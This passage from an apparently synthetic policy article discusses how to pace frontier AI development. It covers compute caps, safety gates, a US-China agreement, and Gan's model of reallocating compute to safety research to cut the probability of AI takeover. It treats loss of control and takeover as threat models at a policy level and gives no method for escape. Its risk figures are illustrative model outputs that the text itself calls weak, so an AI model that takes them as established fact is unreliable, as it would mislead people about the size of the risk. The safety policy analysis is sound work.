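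Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown is probably enough, though he notes that Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. Amodei's September plan included coordination with China as its third step, alongside continued export controls. The disagreement is more about how much depends on that step. The US might be able to give safety researchers another year or two on its own, but if they need ten, even a perfectly enforced American cap is only useful as preparation for a treaty.

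The AI Futures Project's illustrative estimates put the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if AI development continues at full speed, and still at around 40% with good domestic regulation that keeps the US ahead. The project thinks domestic pacing can gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. An agreement would take longer to set up, however, because two rival governments would have to agree on auditors and on how much access to give them.

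China might follow an American pause, since its government also has reasons to want AI development to be safe, or it might treat the pause as a chance to catch up. Lifland's plan allows for both, but Amodei could reply that the US would have lost part of its lead by the time it learned which China had chosen.

### Taking safety compute from customers or from research

If the US has about a year to spare, how companies use it matters. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that wants to do more safety research and must take the chips from either customers or capabilities research.

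The model covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute K doubles every six months. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

F′ = φ(F) × √(xK)

where x is the share of compute spent on capabilities research, and φ rises tenfold as better models speed up the work. The monthly danger of losing control of AI is

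hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of spending a month at a capability level, k is the danger of each increase in capability, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. H is the total hazard over time, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of about 11%. Gan also applies the model to agreements between countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and to competing companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

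Slowing capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability level, but it also means more months of exposure at that level. Moving chips from customers to safety research adds knowledge without delaying any capability level. Gan looks for the split of chips that minimises risk under two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and no capability level may arrive more than 12 months late. The second limit accounts for a rival who could catch up.

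If the shares of compute stay constant, taking compute from customers can raise safety research from 5% to about 15% of the total, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more safety research early works better, because early knowledge protects against all the later danger. In the best rule Gan tested that takes the extra compute from customers, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5% halfway up the capability scale. This cuts the probability from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

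At that budget, also cutting capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. It helps much more with larger budgets. The table shows the remaining probability of catastrophe, starting from 75%. "Reusable" means chips no longer needed for capabilities research after the takeoff can serve customers immediately.

| Services customers may lose | Only customers pay | Research may pay too, chips reusable | Research may pay too, chips not reusable |
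|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

Reusable chips make delay expensive, because customers have to wait longer for a large increase in the compute that serves them.

The baseline result, which assumes that capabilities research uses half of all compute, seems to weigh against a compute cap. Most of the benefit in that result comes from taking compute away from customers, whereas Dean and Larsen would give customers most of the compute that a cap frees. But if capabilities research uses more than about 64% of compute, taking compute from that research is better than taking it from customers, whether or not the chips are reusable. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company uses 66% for capabilities research. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than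 serving paying customers, although this includes free users, internal use and some safety work.

With a research share of 65% and chips that can't be reused, also cutting research lowers the risk by another 8.5 percentage points, rather than 0.9. Using Anthropic's figures, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capabilities research. That supports a cap, but one that sends much more of the freed compute to safety research, especially early on. Gan's formula also implies that cutting the research share from 66% to 20% at the start would lengthen the 18-month takeoff by about seven months, and cutting it to 15% would lengthen it by about nine. Both delays are within the 12-month limit.

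The percentages deserve little weight. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project's example and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well and, in the baseline, that it doesn't advance capabilities. The AI Futures Project, however, expects most research to advance both safety and capabilities to some degree.

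The assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff matters even more. When Gan tested a fixed split with the same budget but let the danger continue, the probability of catastrophe was 99%. Someone who shares Lifland's doubts about aligning superintelligent AI would have good reason to reject the baseline. Continuing danger changes the conclusion about which source should give up compute less than it changes the risk figures, since it hardly moves the dividing line between the two sources. That conclusion is more sensitive to how customers value extra compute. If its value to them falls off faster than the square root implies, the compute should come from capabilities research even in the baseline.

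### What could pass

Leicht divides pacing into input limits, safety gates and speed limits, and would combine them in sequence. A compute cap is an input limit and risk-based blocking is a safety gate, while Amodei describes his waiting period as a speed limit. Leicht expects the US to try some form of pacing soon, with or without a deal with China. He thinks politicians no longer accept the "but China" objection as a sufficient reason to do nothing, because the American lead is large enough and AI is changing fast.

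Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and to agree on. They also appeal to people who aren't especially worried about AI taking over. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move compute from research to serving users, and that David Sacks, who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, has similarly argued for devoting more compute to products. A cap could therefore attract a broader coalition than a rule based on the danger of AI. Leicht's immediate concern is that companies could easily game a cap.

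Safety gates require someone to make contested judgements. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both public releases and internal use, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees despite seeing many huge problems, because he trusts the companies' own judgement even less. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. This would be harder with a compute cap, because a cap applies to every frontier company alike.

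The companies have so far agreed more readily to oversight than to limits. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and have independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

Leicht worries that if politicians want to slow AI before anybody has worked out a better method, they will use a blunt one. They might shut down a company or two, forbid the deployment of new models, or require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. He thinks even people who want fast progress could support pacing, since it might prevent a harsher crackdown.

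The AI Futures Project regards using all compute to serve customers as a blunt but acceptable stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation. A ban on public release alone would be much worse, because AI companies could still use the unreleased models for research.
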